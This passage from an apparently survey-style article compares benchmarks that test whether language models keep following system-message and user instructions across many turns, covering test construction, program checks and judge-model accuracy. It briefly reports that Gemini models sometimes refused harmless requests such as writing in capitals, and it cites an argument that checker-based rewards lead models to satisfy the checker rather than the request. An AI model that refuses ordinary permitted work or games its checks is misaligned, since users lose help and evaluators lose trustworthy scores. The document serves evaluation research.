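# Benchmarks for system-message and multi-turn instruction following

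## What the benchmarks test and the terms they use

Benchmarks for system-message and multi-turn instruction following test whether a language model keeps following its instructions as a conversation goes on. The instructions may come from a developer, in a system message placed before the conversation, or from the user, in an earlier message. Each benchmark has a set of test conversations, a way of checking the model's replies, and a formula that turns the checks into a score. A company that gives its assistant a rule needs the assistant to follow it in the tenth reply as well as the first.

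### The conversation as one text

A chat model keeps no memory between replies. Each time the user writes, the software around the model sends it the whole conversation again as a single text, with markers that show who wrote each part. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, does this by joining all earlier prompts and replies to the new prompt and giving the model the combined text.

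The text the model reads begins with the system message, also called the system prompt, in which the developer sets rules for every reply. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Peking University and the company Baichuan, describes it as something a developer can specify when opening a session, which then stays at the beginning of the text and should govern the whole conversation. The system message normally appears only once, so by the user's fifth question, nine other messages (five from the user, four from the model) separate the rules from the model's next reply. At turn n, the number is 2n − 1. The benchmarks are meant to test whether these intervening messages make the model less likely to follow the rules.

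### Turns, steps and standing instructions

A furniture shop's customer-service assistant might have a system message that tells it to answer questions about the shop's products, never quote prices, and end every reply with "Glad to help". A customer asks whether a table comes in oak, and the assistant answers. One user message and the model's reply to it make up a turn. A constraint is a requirement that can be checked separately from the rest, and this system message puts two on the reply. A reply that gives the table's price and ends with "Glad to help" breaks the constraint on prices but satisfies the one on the ending. Adherence means that a reply satisfies the constraints in force when the model writes it. The verifier is the program or judging model that decides whether it does.

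Both of the shop's rules are also standing instructions, which hold for all later replies until someone changes them. Many other constraints apply to only one reply, such as "answer this one in a single sentence". The customer can also create a standing instruction in the middle of the conversation, for example by writing "from now on, call me Dr Lind". *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent multi-turn benchmark, gives each constraint c_j a turn t_j at which the system message or the user states it, with t_j = 0 for the system message. The constraint stays in force from that turn to the end of the conversation. The shop's two rules have t_j = 0, so if the customer asks to be called Dr Lind at turn 4, a correct reply has to satisfy two constraints at turn 3 and three at turn 4.

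An assistant with tools can act before it replies. When the customer writes that the table arrived scratched, for example, the model looks up the order, reads the returns policy and books a collection, then replies. Each action and its result form a step, and the whole sequence of steps on the task is an agent run, which papers call a trajectory. This example has three steps in one turn, but an agent that writes software may take hundreds after a single request. The rules also have to cover more than replies, since the agent can quote a price in an email it sends along the way.

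The published vocabulary tends to blur turns and steps. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, represents an interaction as a sequence (q_1, r_1, …, q_T, r_T). Here q_t may contain a user's message or a tool's output, and r_t may be a reply or an action, so the same index can count turns in a chat and steps in an agent run. The difference matters for standing instructions because an agent can take a hundred steps after a single user message, which leaves the system message far back in the text, behind what is mostly tool output. The text may also outgrow the model's context window. Li and colleagues note that the software then has to cut it, summarise it or fetch the relevant parts from elsewhere.

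### IFEval and its ceiling

The practice of checking constraints by program owes most to IFEval, a Google benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. There is no clear standard for whether a reply has "a funny tone", human raters are slow and expensive, and a model acting as judge may be wrong. IFEval therefore uses only what Zhou and colleagues call verifiable instructions, those for which a simple, deterministic program can decide whether the reply complies. They list 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, output in JSON format or a ban on commas. To make the test prompts, they added one to three of these at random to the end of a basic request, used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked and edited the results by hand. The set has 541 prompts.

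Half of the furniture shop's rulebook can be checked directly, because one of the 25 types asks for an exact closing phrase with nothing after it. The rule about prices is harder to check. The nearest type forbids particular words, which only approximates the rule. A program with such a list would catch "$400" but miss "four hundred and it's yours", and it would fail a reply that follows the rule by saying "I can't discuss prices".

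Even a check for a required closing phrase can wrongly fail a reply, for example when the model puts the phrase in bold and the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict and a loose score. A reply passes the loose check if any of eight versions passes: the original, and those made by removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. But the loose check can also wrongly pass a reply. If the required phrase is "Glad to help" and the reply adds a line of chatter after it, the reply fails the strict check but passes the loose one, because removing the last line removes the chatter.

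IFEval cannot show whether a model keeps following an instruction, because each prompt gets exactly one reply. An assistant that used the closing phrase once and never again would get full marks for it. The constraint is also in the same message as the request, so no other messages come between them. This gap motivated both multi-turn benchmarks from 2024. Qin and colleagues object that single-turn data leaves out the interaction between a system message and the user, and He and colleagues point out that real conversations often run to ten turns or more.

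IFEval has little room left to measure improvement in what it tests. In 2023 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts by the strict criterion. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* post of February 2026 lists scores from 90.9 to 94.8 for six large models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Smaller models now score as high. The model card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page reports 95.0 for an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Qwen figures come from a company that developed some of the models compared, and it gives one number per model without naming the variant of the score. Still, Xu and colleagues also describe frontier models as near perfect on IFEval. If the figures are shares of the 541 prompts, the sampling error at this level is about one percentage point, so many of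 the remaining differences between models could be noise.

Such scores may overstate how well the models follow instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraint types, on which leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose some of the new constraints for being challenging (one demands a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions), so part of the gap is due to difficulty. Models have since improved on IFBench. The six in Alibaba Cloud's table score between 58.0 and 76.5, still well below their IFEval scores.

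Another weakness of IFEval is that it doesn't score whether a response does the task. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words, so a short wrong answer passes just as a short right one does. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIFT* that reusing the same checking programs as a training reward encourages models to satisfy the checker at the expense of the request.

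### Three abilities in one score

Suppose the furniture assistant breaks its rule against giving prices by telling a customer at turn 5 what the table costs. It may be bad at the rule itself, for instance because it does not treat "around four hundred" as a price. It may follow the rule on its own but not when it must also use the closing phrase and meet the customer's other requests. Or it may have followed both rules at turn 1 and stopped following one of them by turn 5. Only the last of these is a failure of persistence, and a single score for turn 5 is not enough to distinguish it from the other two.

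Models are less reliable at the first ability, satisfying a constraint at all, than the IFEval figures suggest. Xu and colleagues took their program-checked constraints from IFBench, and the 14 models they tested satisfied only 37.5% of them on average. These constraints are demanding, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The same models satisfied 90.6% of requirements of the kind users routinely state, such as keeping up a persona. Judging models did most of the scoring for these requirements.

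Satisfying several constraints at once is harder partly because each added constraint is another chance to fail. If an assistant keeps each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently, it keeps all ten only about 60% of the time. In the original IFEval results, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. Xu and colleagues count a task as passed only if the reply satisfies every constraint. On average, their models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, while the rate for individual constraints showed no such decline.

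Constraints seem to interfere with each other under heavier loads. Goldstein and colleagues had models draft documents in a single turn from an outline, with separate constraints on each section, and mainly scored the share of constraints each draft satisfied. Compounding alone would not lower this share. But on short outlines, it fell between the lightest and heaviest loads from 0.71 to 0.47 for the small model GPT-5 nano, from 0.92 to 0.81 for Claude Fable 5, and from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.5. When the constraints applied to the whole document instead, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 0.65. Some of that shortfall may come from errors by the judging model, which did not always agree with human annotators, but strong models of 2026 evidently still miss constraints even in a single turn.

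The third ability, still satisfying a constraint later, can be measured only by comparing earlier and later replies. Suppose the furniture assistant always includes the closing phrase when that is its only rule, and follows the price rule in 95 of 100 first replies when that is its only rule. Given both rules, it follows both in 90 of 100 first replies and in 80 of 100 replies at turn 5. A benchmark that scores only turn 5 would report 80%. Of the 20 missing points, five belong to the first ability, five to the second and ten to the third. This subtraction is fair only if the customer's request is equally hard at both turns. If the first message asks about oak and the fifth asks "so how much is it?", the drop may come entirely from the change in question rather than the turns in between.

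A test of persistence needs a standing instruction, some conversation after it, and a check on a later reply. IFBench has a multi-turn setting, but it does not test persistence. The user makes a request, gets an answer, and then asks for a rewrite that obeys some constraint. The constraint arrives in the last message, so the model does not have to keep following an instruction from an earlier turn.

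SysBench, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, has 500 system messages containing standing instructions, each followed by five user turns. A judging model checks every reply against a hand-written list of the constraints that apply to it. About a fifth of the user messages contradict the system message.

Multi-IF puts the instructions in the user's messages. It extends IFEval's prompts to three turns and eight languages, and still uses programs to check the responses. Each later turn adds an instruction while the earlier ones still apply, so a model may score lower at turn 3 because it has more instructions to follow, because it no longer follows an earlier one, or both.

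## How the test conversations are built

A lower score at a later turn can mean different things, depending on what the benchmark's developers put between the instruction and the scored reply.

### Rules in a system message

To build SysBench, Qin and colleagues collected thousands of system messages from online logs and filtered out duplicates and noise. From the rest, 21 trained annotators picked 500 and edited them so that each describes its task clearly and contains a variety of constraints. The team gathered user conversations for each system message, written with help from GPT-4o, and the annotators reworked five user turns per system message by hand. Each of the resulting 2,500 user messages has a hand-written checklist of constraints, with an average of 2.38 entries.

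The constraints fall into six types. A content constraint specifies something the reply must include, such as the furniture shop's closing phrase, "Glad to help". An action constraint requires the model to do something or refuse to, such as adding 1 to the correct answer of every maths problem. Format constraints govern layout and length (no sentence over 20 words, for example), and style constraints govern tone. A role constraint gives the model an identity, such as a spy named Alex, while a background constraint describes a setting the replies must fit, such as a future in which people travel between stars. Roles and backgrounds are rarer in the data because a system message seldom has more than one of each.

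Qin and colleagues also label each user message by its relation to the system message. In an aligned message, the user asks for something the model can provide without breaking a rule, as when the shop's customer asks whether a table comes in oak. A misaligned message conflicts with the rules, as when the customer asks "So how much is it?" and the correct reply is to withhold the price. SysBench has 1,951 aligned messages and 549 misaligned ones. Failures on misaligned messages are harder to interpret, because a model that gives the price may have lost track of the rule or may have prioritized the customer's request over it. Qin and colleagues do not report how many misaligned messages fall at each of the five turns, so uneven numbers of them could partly explain a difference in results between turns.

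The sessions also come in two types. In the 144 parallel sessions, each user message stands alone, so the model needs only the system message and the current question. In the 356 dependent sessions, later messages build on earlier ones, so the model also has to take the earlier turns into account. Misaligned messages make up 23% of the parallel sessions and 21% of the dependent ones, too small a gap to explain much of any difference in results between the two types.

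Qin and colleagues print one dependent session in full, number 231. Its system message tells the model to act as a policy adviser and lists six rules. One rule requires every reply to name a specific policy or regulation. Each of the other five applies only when the user's message contains a trigger, and the session's five turns trigger them one after another.

| Turn | What the user writes | Rule that the message triggers | Reference reply |
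|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hello", then a question about which taxes a new business should watch | Introduce yourself before answering if the user says "hello" | Introduces itself and lists five taxes |
| 2 | A question about the penalties for tax evasion (misaligned) | Refuse in a serious tone | Refuses |
| 3 | A question about data security rules, with a request for suggestions | Give at least three suggestions | Names three laws and gives a suggestion under each |
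| 4 | A question about labour law and avoiding disputes | Include a set sentence that names the main labour laws | Gives the sentence, then details and advice |
| 5 | A question about protecting intellectual property | Answer in English | Switches from Chinese to English |

Most of this session tests whether the model remembers a rule until it applies. The rule about English first applies at turn 5, so there is no earlier reply under the same rule to compare with. If a model does worse at turn 5 than at turn 1, the reason may be that switching languages is harder than greeting the user, rather than that the model forgot the rule.

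Only the rule about naming a regulation recurs, and it is unclear whether it covers turn 2, where the reference reply is a refusal that names no regulation. Either the checklist exempts refusals or the reference reply breaks the rule. Turns 4 and 5 arguably also trigger the rule on suggestions, since the user asks how to avoid disputes and how to protect the company's products. A person had to decide such cases when writing the checklists, and those decisions affect the score.

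### Instructions that the user adds, replaces or drops

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things a user can do at any turn: add an instruction, cancel one, replace one with another, or change nothing. The user changes nothing in SysBench and only adds instructions in Multi-IF.

An English conversation in Multi-IF begins with an IFEval prompt and its one to three instructions. For each of the next two turns, He and colleagues drew an instruction type at random from IFEval's list and had Llama 3.1 405B phrase it as a user message that fits the earlier prompts. For example, the type "all uppercase" became a request to write the entire response in English and in capital letters. By turn 3, a reply has to satisfy three to five instructions. A follow-up like the one about capitals is not a request for new content, so the tested model is in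 effect revising its previous reply and can often follow an earlier instruction by preserving what already satisfies it.

In Multi-IF, He and colleagues count a conversation as correct only if the model has followed every instruction from the first turn to the current one. They also removed conversations whose instructions contradict each other across turns, which would have been unnecessary if the old instructions no longer applied. Robinette and colleagues, however, describe Multi-IF as a benchmark in which each later turn stops the old instruction and adds a new one.

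Llama 3.1 405B also translated the English conversations into French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese. Human annotators checked that the translations were faithful and sounded natural, and rewrote 15% of them. He and colleagues left out instructions that make no sense in the target language, such as writing in capital letters for Chinese, and deleted prompts that had become politically or religiously sensitive in translation. English has the most of the 4,501 final conversations, and the languages don't share exactly the same ones, so part of a gap in scores between two languages may come from different tasks.

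Three turns are too few to show a gradual decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, built conversations of 50 turns around constraints that real users had written. They took a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and had a language model extract constraints on language, style, format and length from the English ones. After removing duplicates and unsafe entries, they tested each constraint on 100 random tasks with three judging models. It had to pass each of three filters in at least 70% of the tasks:

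- The constraint fits the task. A demand for a Python function fits few questions, so it fails.
- Models break the constraint when nobody has asked for it. This excludes "Answer in proper English".
- The judges agree on whether a reply satisfies it. This excludes "Write a creative response".

The second filter matters for measuring persistence because a model could satisfy "Answer in proper English" while no longer taking the instruction into account, and the lapse would go undetected. The 1,446 remaining constraints include "Don't use the word 'and'", "Communicate completely in Dutch" and "All responses must be snarky".

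These constraints are worded realistically, but how long they apply is less realistic. A user who asked for two paragraphs probably meant the request for one reply, while SEQUOR applies it to every reply by adding a template such as "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule".

The questions in SEQUOR are synthetic. A language model gave each of 200 invented personas an agenda for the day, then wrote 50 open-ended questions that the persona might ask along the way. No question depends on an earlier answer, so in SysBench's terms the conversations are parallel. Canaverde and colleagues use the same questions in five regimes that differ only in their constraints:

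- **Single:** the user gives one constraint at turn 1, and it holds to the end.
- **Tuples:** the user gives three constraints at turn 1, and all of them hold to the end.
- **Replace:** the user starts with one constraint and replaces it every 5 or every 10 turns.
- **Add:** the user starts with one constraint and adds another every 5 or every 10 turns, up to three.
- **Everything:** after random gaps of one to five turns, the user gives up to three constraints, which either join the earlier ones or replace them.

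Replace and Add each have two versions, which brings the total to seven sets of 200 conversations, or 1,400 conversations. Single comes closest to a clean test of persistence, because the constraint stays the same and the design doesn't make later questions harder. Replace helps separate the age of a constraint from the length of the conversation, which increase together in Single. A constraint given at turn 41 is new although the conversation is already long, so a model that follows it well there has no general difficulty with long conversations.

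When the history outgrows a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest text. This could distort the results for Single, Tuples and Add, where the oldest text includes an instruction that is still in force but that the model no longer receives. The conversations in Single average about 41,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and most of the models can take 128,000 or more. Still, Canaverde and colleagues observed that some models ran out of space in certain cases.

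*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which both the topic and the constraints change during a conversation. An annotator produced its 541 starting topics by removing the constraints from IFEval's prompts. At each turn, a random process continues the current topic, opens a new one or returns to an old one, and then adds, removes or changes constraints on that topic. A language model turns the result into a user message in the style of an invented persona. Automatic checkers test whether the message conveys the right topic and constraints, and human annotators review messages that still fail after three attempts.

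Each constraint in EvolIF belongs to a topic rather than to the whole conversation. In the published sample dialogue, the user asks for a happy song to win support for a new school playground, then asks for the reply to begin with the word "kids". Later the user switches to a restaurant and asks for a weird description of it for senior readers. When the user returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points, the happy tone and the opening word apply again, although the user doesn't repeat them. The model has to keep track of each topic's constraints separately, so a failure may mean that it applied those of the wrong topic.

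How long an EvolIF conversation lasts depends on the model. Jia and colleagues give the simulated user a patience score P, which starts at a maximum of 3. After each reply,

P_t = P_{t−1} − 1 if the reply breaks any constraint, and P_t = 3 otherwise.

The conversation ends when P reaches 0, which happens after three failures in a row. If a model passes four turns, fails two, passes one and then fails three, its conversation ends after turn 10. A model that kept failing two turns and passing the third would never trigger the rule.

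The idea comes from flow theory in psychology, which holds that people absorbed in an activity can withstand minor disruptions but not prolonged failure. Jia and colleagues found no agreed value for a user's patience and chose 3 as a practical default. The rule helpfully gives strong models longer tests, but it makes the later turns harder to interpret. A conversation reaches turn 20 only if the model has avoided three failures in a row, so the replies at turn 20 are a favourable sample of the model's behaviour. The current version has 150 dialogues with 4,519 user turns, about 30 each, and the same process can generate more.

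### Who writes the earlier replies

The earlier replies in a test conversation come either from the model under test (own history) or from the benchmark, which gives every model the same text (fixed history). SysBench, Multi-IF, SEQUOR and EvolIF use own history in their main tests.

Keeping a model's own earlier replies in the conversation matches real chats, but it means that two models at turn 5 are responding to different texts. If the furniture assistant leaves out the closing phrase at turn 1, the conversation at turn 2 already contains an example of a reply without it, and a failure at turn 5 may partly result from that first mistake. SysBench includes a reference reply for each turn, which makes it possible to check for this effect. In an additional experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the models' own earlier replies with these reference replies.

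Using the model's own replies as the conversation history can also cause problems when the user's messages are scripted. The developers wrote those messages before any tested model had replied, so when a session's later messages depend on earlier replies, the user may refer to something the model never said. For example, the shop's customer might write "I'll take the second one you mentioned" when the assistant has mentioned only one table. The next reply would probably be poor for reasons unrelated to the rules. SEQUOR avoids this by using questions that don't depend on earlier answers, but as a result its conversations never build on what came before.

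With a fixed history, developers can decide what the earlier replies look like. Robinette and colleagues do this in their benchmark, VerIFY, which has 28 instructions, such as starting each response with "Indeed", in ten formats. The user gives the instruction in the first message. Filler turns follow, taken from either a trivia question-and-answer set or a collection of everyday dialogues. In the last turn, the user asks one of ten test questions written for that instruction, and the benchmark scores only the reply to this question. Five of the ten are adversarial. For example, one instruction makes "green" a password that the model must never use, and one of its adversarial questions is what colour grass is on a sunny day.

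The filler has three versions. The base version keeps the assistant's replies from the source, which may or may not follow the instruction. In the "follows" version all the replies follow it, and in the "rogue" version none do. Comparing the last two shows how much the earlier replies influence the final one. A history made of the model's own replies shows this less directly, because a model that has followed the instruction throughout is usually also good at following it.

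VerIFY has no system messages, which Robinette and colleagues list as a limitation, although they present their subject as adherence to system instructions. Its conversations are also short for their number of turns. With 50 turns, the base version averages about 4,700 tokens when the filler is trivia and 2,800 when it is dialogue, compared with about 41,000 for SEQUOR's Single regime. Results at turn 50 can therefore involve very different amounts of text between the instruction and the reply.

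Xu and colleagues also fix the history and score only the last reply, but they wanted conversations that develop naturally. For the part of COMPLEXIF that programs check, a language model first reduced requests from older benchmarks to their basic tasks. Another model, acting as the user, planned 4 to 10 messages per conversation, all asking only for content. Xu and colleagues then drew one to three constraints from IFBench and had a model work them into the planned messages, always placing the first constraint in the opening request. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant, and the simulated user adapted each message to the assistant's last reply, for example by pointing out that it had missed the request. This solves the problem of the scripted user only for the model that took part, because every other model receives the finished conversation up to the last user message and writes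 the final reply.

This part has 1,245 tasks. Another 1,471 tasks cover requirements such as tone or persona, with a median of six per task. These conversations have 1 to 10 turns, and 529 include a system message.

COMPLEXIF scores one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how adherence changes within a conversation. It can only compare short conversations with long ones, which contain different tasks. VerIFY has the same limitation to a lesser degree, because it uses the same instructions and test questions at every length.

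### Whether a task is possible

Accumulating constraints can also make a task impossible. If the customer asks for one-sentence answers and later for at least 800 words, hardly any model will manage both. In a benchmark with many such pairs, scores would fall as the conversation went on, even for a model that never forgot anything. Benchmark developers guard against this to different degrees.

He and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B search the conversations for conflicts, and human reviewers then removed the conversations that contained one. Jia and colleagues instead sorted EvolIF's constraints into 12 groups, such as length, letter case or emotional tone, so that any two constraints in the same group conflict, and they allow each topic at most one constraint from each group. This prevents a reply from having to be both all uppercase and all lowercase, but it doesn't prevent conflicts between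 groups. For example, a reply that begins with the word "kids" can't be valid JSON. Jia and colleagues describe no check for such pairs.

Canaverde and colleagues tested their sets of three constraints on sample tasks. They kept a set if, for at least 70% of the tasks, the judges found the constraints compatible and at least one of several models satisfied all three in a reply. Since a set could fail on up to 30% of the sample tasks, some questions in SEQUOR may have no good answer under their constraints. This would lower the scores at all turns about equally, so it should have little effect on the decline over the 50 turns of the Tuples regime.

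COMPLEXIF has the strictest check. At the end of the conversation, the model that acted as the assistant gets up to eight attempts at the final reply. Xu and colleagues keep the task only if at least one attempt satisfies every constraint, so a low score on the remaining tasks cannot be due to impossible demands. But the filter left mostly tasks with a single constraint, and Xu and colleagues had to discard many of these to restore the balance. The surviving tasks with three constraints are presumably among the easier ones of their kind.

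The filter may also favour Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for filtering. It played the assistant in all tasks on tone, persona and similar requirements, and it is one of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested on them. It was therefore tested on histories it wrote itself, in tasks it had already solved at least once.

### The choices that decide what a score means

The table below compares the six benchmarks. The benchmarks whose conversations reach 50 turns put their instructions in user messages, while those with rules in a system message have at most ten turns. So none tests whether a model still follows a developer's system message late in a long chat.

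| Benchmark | User turns | Place of the instructions | How constraints change | Earlier replies | Turns scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench, Qin and colleagues | 5 | System message | All present from the start; many apply only when triggered | Own; fixed in one extra experiment | All |
| Multi-IF, He and colleagues | 3 | User messages | One more at each later turn | Own | All |
| SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues | 50 | User messages | Constant, replaced, added or mixed, depending on the regime | Own | All |
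| EvolIF, Jia and colleagues | Until three failures in a row | User messages | Added, removed or altered separately for each topic | Own | All until the end |
| VerIFY, Robinette and colleagues | Mostly 10, 25 or 50 | First user message; every user message in one experiment | One instruction, constant | Fixed | Last |
| COMPLEXIF, program-checked part, Xu and colleagues | 4 to 10 | User messages | One to three, added over the conversation | Fixed | Last |
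| COMPLEXIF, tone and persona part, Xu and colleagues | 1 to 10 | User messages; also a system message in 529 tasks | Up to 20 requirements, present from the start or added | Fixed | Last |

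## How each reply is checked

Multi-IF checks replies with programs, SysBench and SEQUOR use judging models, and COMPLEXIF uses both. The programs and judging models all make mistakes, and some of these can make it look like the model being tested has lost track of its instructions.

### Checks by program

A program can decide most format constraints, because the verdict depends only on the characters in the reply. Suppose the furniture shop's customer writes "Capital letters only, please, I've lost my glasses". A simplified check looks like this:

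```
function all_capitals(text):
    return text has at least one letter
       and text has no lower-case letter

strict = all_capitals(reply)
loose  = strict or all_capitals(reply without its first sentence)
```

The program reads nothing but the reply, so the length of the conversation can't affect its verdict.

The last two lines are the strict and loose checks, which Multi-IF takes from IFEval. Multi-IF gives the example of a user who asks for a reply in capitals and a model that opens with "Certainly, here is the revised version" before writing the rest in capitals. The reply fails the strict check because of its opening sentence, but it passes the loose check.

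Such openings probably matter more in Multi-IF than in IFEval. There is nothing to revise at turn 1, but at turns 2 and 3 the user often asks for a change to the previous reply, which is when a model is most likely to announce a revised version. Strict scores could therefore fall after turn 1 even if the revised text itself follows every instruction. The sentence also contains a comma, so it would break IFEval's ban on commas. He and colleagues average strict and loose scores in their main results, which reduces this effect but also hides its size.

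A program applies the rule exactly as coded, which may differ from how a person would read it. One COMPLEXIF task asks for a poem in which each sentence starts with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program rejected the poem, though some readers would have accepted it. In IFBench, the check for nested bullet points fails any reply that has an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single bold word can fail a reply. Xu and colleagues left out the nested-bullet constraint.

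Checking programs also change. When Xu and colleagues updated theirs to the latest IFBench code, the reference replies for three tasks stopped passing. They kept these tasks and count them as failures for every model. Three tasks out of 1,245 hardly affect the scores, but teams using different versions of a checker may get slightly different results.

If every model fails a constraint, the constraint may be very hard or the program that checks it may be faulty. One COMPLEXIF constraint requires a story of 26 sentences beginning with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed it in all 369 of their combined attempts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it in 4 of 31 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2, so the program accepts a correct story.

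Some replies fail for reasons unrelated to the constraint. In the program-checked part of COMPLEXIF, 249 of 17,430 replies were empty, and 246 of these came from proprietary models, some of whose providers filter certain prompts. Xu and colleagues count an empty reply as a failure. He and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes refused harmless requests, such as writing in capitals. A refusal that isn't in capitals fails the capitals check, although the model may have understood the instruction.

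### Checks by a judging model

Programs cannot check many of the rules in system messages. In one COMPLEXIF task, the system message describes "Pixel", a social media strategist whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and who must acknowledge this when asked about later trends. At turn 5, the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept up Pixel's playful tone and included an emoji, but it presented its advice as current. A program can detect the emoji, but checking whether the reply acknowledges the knowledge cutoff requires reading it for meaning. In this part of COMPLEXIF, programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 requirements and judging models check the other 7,959.

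SysBench uses GPT-4o as the judge for all its checks. Qin and colleagues run it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. For each reply, they give the judge a single prompt containing the system message, all earlier messages and replies, the user's current message, the reply to it and the hand-written checklist for that message. They tell the judge to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no for each constraint on the checklist.

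In the furniture shop, suppose the customer asks at turn 5 "So how much is it?" and the assistant writes "I can't quote prices, but it's a bit under four hundred. Glad to help". The checklist for this message might be:

1. The reply does not reveal the price.
2. The reply ends with "Glad to help".

The judge should answer no to 1 and yes to 2. Without a checklist, the judge would first have to work out from the system message which rules apply to this question and what each requires. With the checklist, annotators have already made those decisions, so the judge only has to compare the reply with a short list.

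### Which constraints are in force

The annotators write a separate checklist for each user message because many rules apply only some of the time. For example, if the judge applied the rule about English before turn 5 of SysBench's session 231, it would mark correct replies in Chinese as wrong.

Counting a rule as satisfied whenever it doesn't apply would cause the opposite problem by inflating scores. Session 231 has six rules and five turns, which makes 30 rule-reply combinations. On the simplest reading, the rule applies in only ten of them, five for the rule about naming a regulation and one for each of the other rules. A benchmark that counted the other 20 as satisfied would give 67% to a model that broke every rule each time it applied.

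When instructions change during the conversation, the list used to check replies must be updated. If a customer who asked to be called Dr Lind later says "Anna is fine", checking against the old list would fail a reply that correctly calls her Anna. In SEQUOR, by Canaverde and colleagues, the judge separately checks each constraint in force at that turn, and constraints the user has replaced are removed from the list.

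A list can also contain requirements that the verifier cannot check. COMPLEXIF scores only the last reply, but some of its requirements originally concerned a particular earlier reply or the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues removed 462 such requirements. This left 17 tasks with no requirements, so they dropped those tasks.

### How accurate the judges are

The three benchmarks give their judges different information, and their developers tested the judges in different ways.

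| Benchmark | Judge | What the judge reads | Constraints per prompt | Test of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench, Qin and colleagues | GPT-4o | System message, earlier turns, current message and reply | All on the checklist | Agreement with people |
| SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues | GPT-oss-120B | The reply only | One | Answers written to satisfy or break a constraint |
| COMPLEXIF, tone and persona part, Xu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | The conversation and the final reply | All that need a judge | Agreement between the judges |

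Qin and colleagues report that their judge was over 94% consistent with human evaluations. They don't say how many verdicts they compared, which models wrote the replies, or whether agreement was the same at each turn. The choice of models matters a lot because, going by SysBench's own scores, a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would be right about 87% of the time on GPT-4o's replies and 47% on those of Qwen2-7B, the weakest model.

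Canaverde and colleagues measured judges' errors on compliant and violating answers separately. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had two proprietary models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, each write two answers per pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that broke it. They then asked four candidate judges whether each answer complied. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they chose, accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers and rejected 98.8% of the violating ones. GLM-4.7 did slightly better overall but cost more to run. All four judges were better at recognizing violations than at confirming compliance.

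Part of that difference may come from the answers. Breaking a constraint on purpose is easier than satisfying it, and Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset of the answers by hand. Some of the supposedly compliant answers may therefore have broken the constraint, and the judge would have been right to reject them. The deliberate violations may also have been more obvious than a real slip, such as one stray "and" in a long reply that should contain none, so the judge may be less strict in practice than the two figures suggest. The constraints were also fairly easy to judge, because the filters for the pool had already removed those on which three judges, including GPT-oss-120B, often disagreed.

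In COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same replies. The share of tasks a model passed varied between judges by 7.1 percentage points on average and by up to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The judges still ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges (1 means an identical order).

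On individual requirements, the judges agreed less than the raw figures imply. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the requirements that needed a judge. But about 90% of these pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.63. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The three pairs of judges range from 0.53 to 0.64. SysBench's figure of over 94% could likewise correspond to only moderate agreement if most of the replies in its test were compliant. A task in this part of COMPLEXIF has 6.8 requirements on average, and a reply has to satisfy all of them, which helps explain how occasional disagreements over single requirements add up to seven points.

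A judge may also favour its own replies. GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the tested models in SysBench, as is GPT-OSS 120B in SEQUOR. Xu and colleagues checked for this bias in COMPLEXIF and saw no clear sign of it. GPT-OSS 120B scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but the gap was at least as large for two unrelated weak models, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 32B.

The paper reports no such check for Claude Opus 4.6, which was both a judge and a tested model. It scored itself about 8.3 points higher than the other judges did, the largest gap for any model. The next largest was 8.0 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family. Its average gap across the tested models was about 5.4 points. This is weak evidence of favouritism, and it doesn't affect which model ranks first, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first under all three judges.

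### What judge errors do to a score

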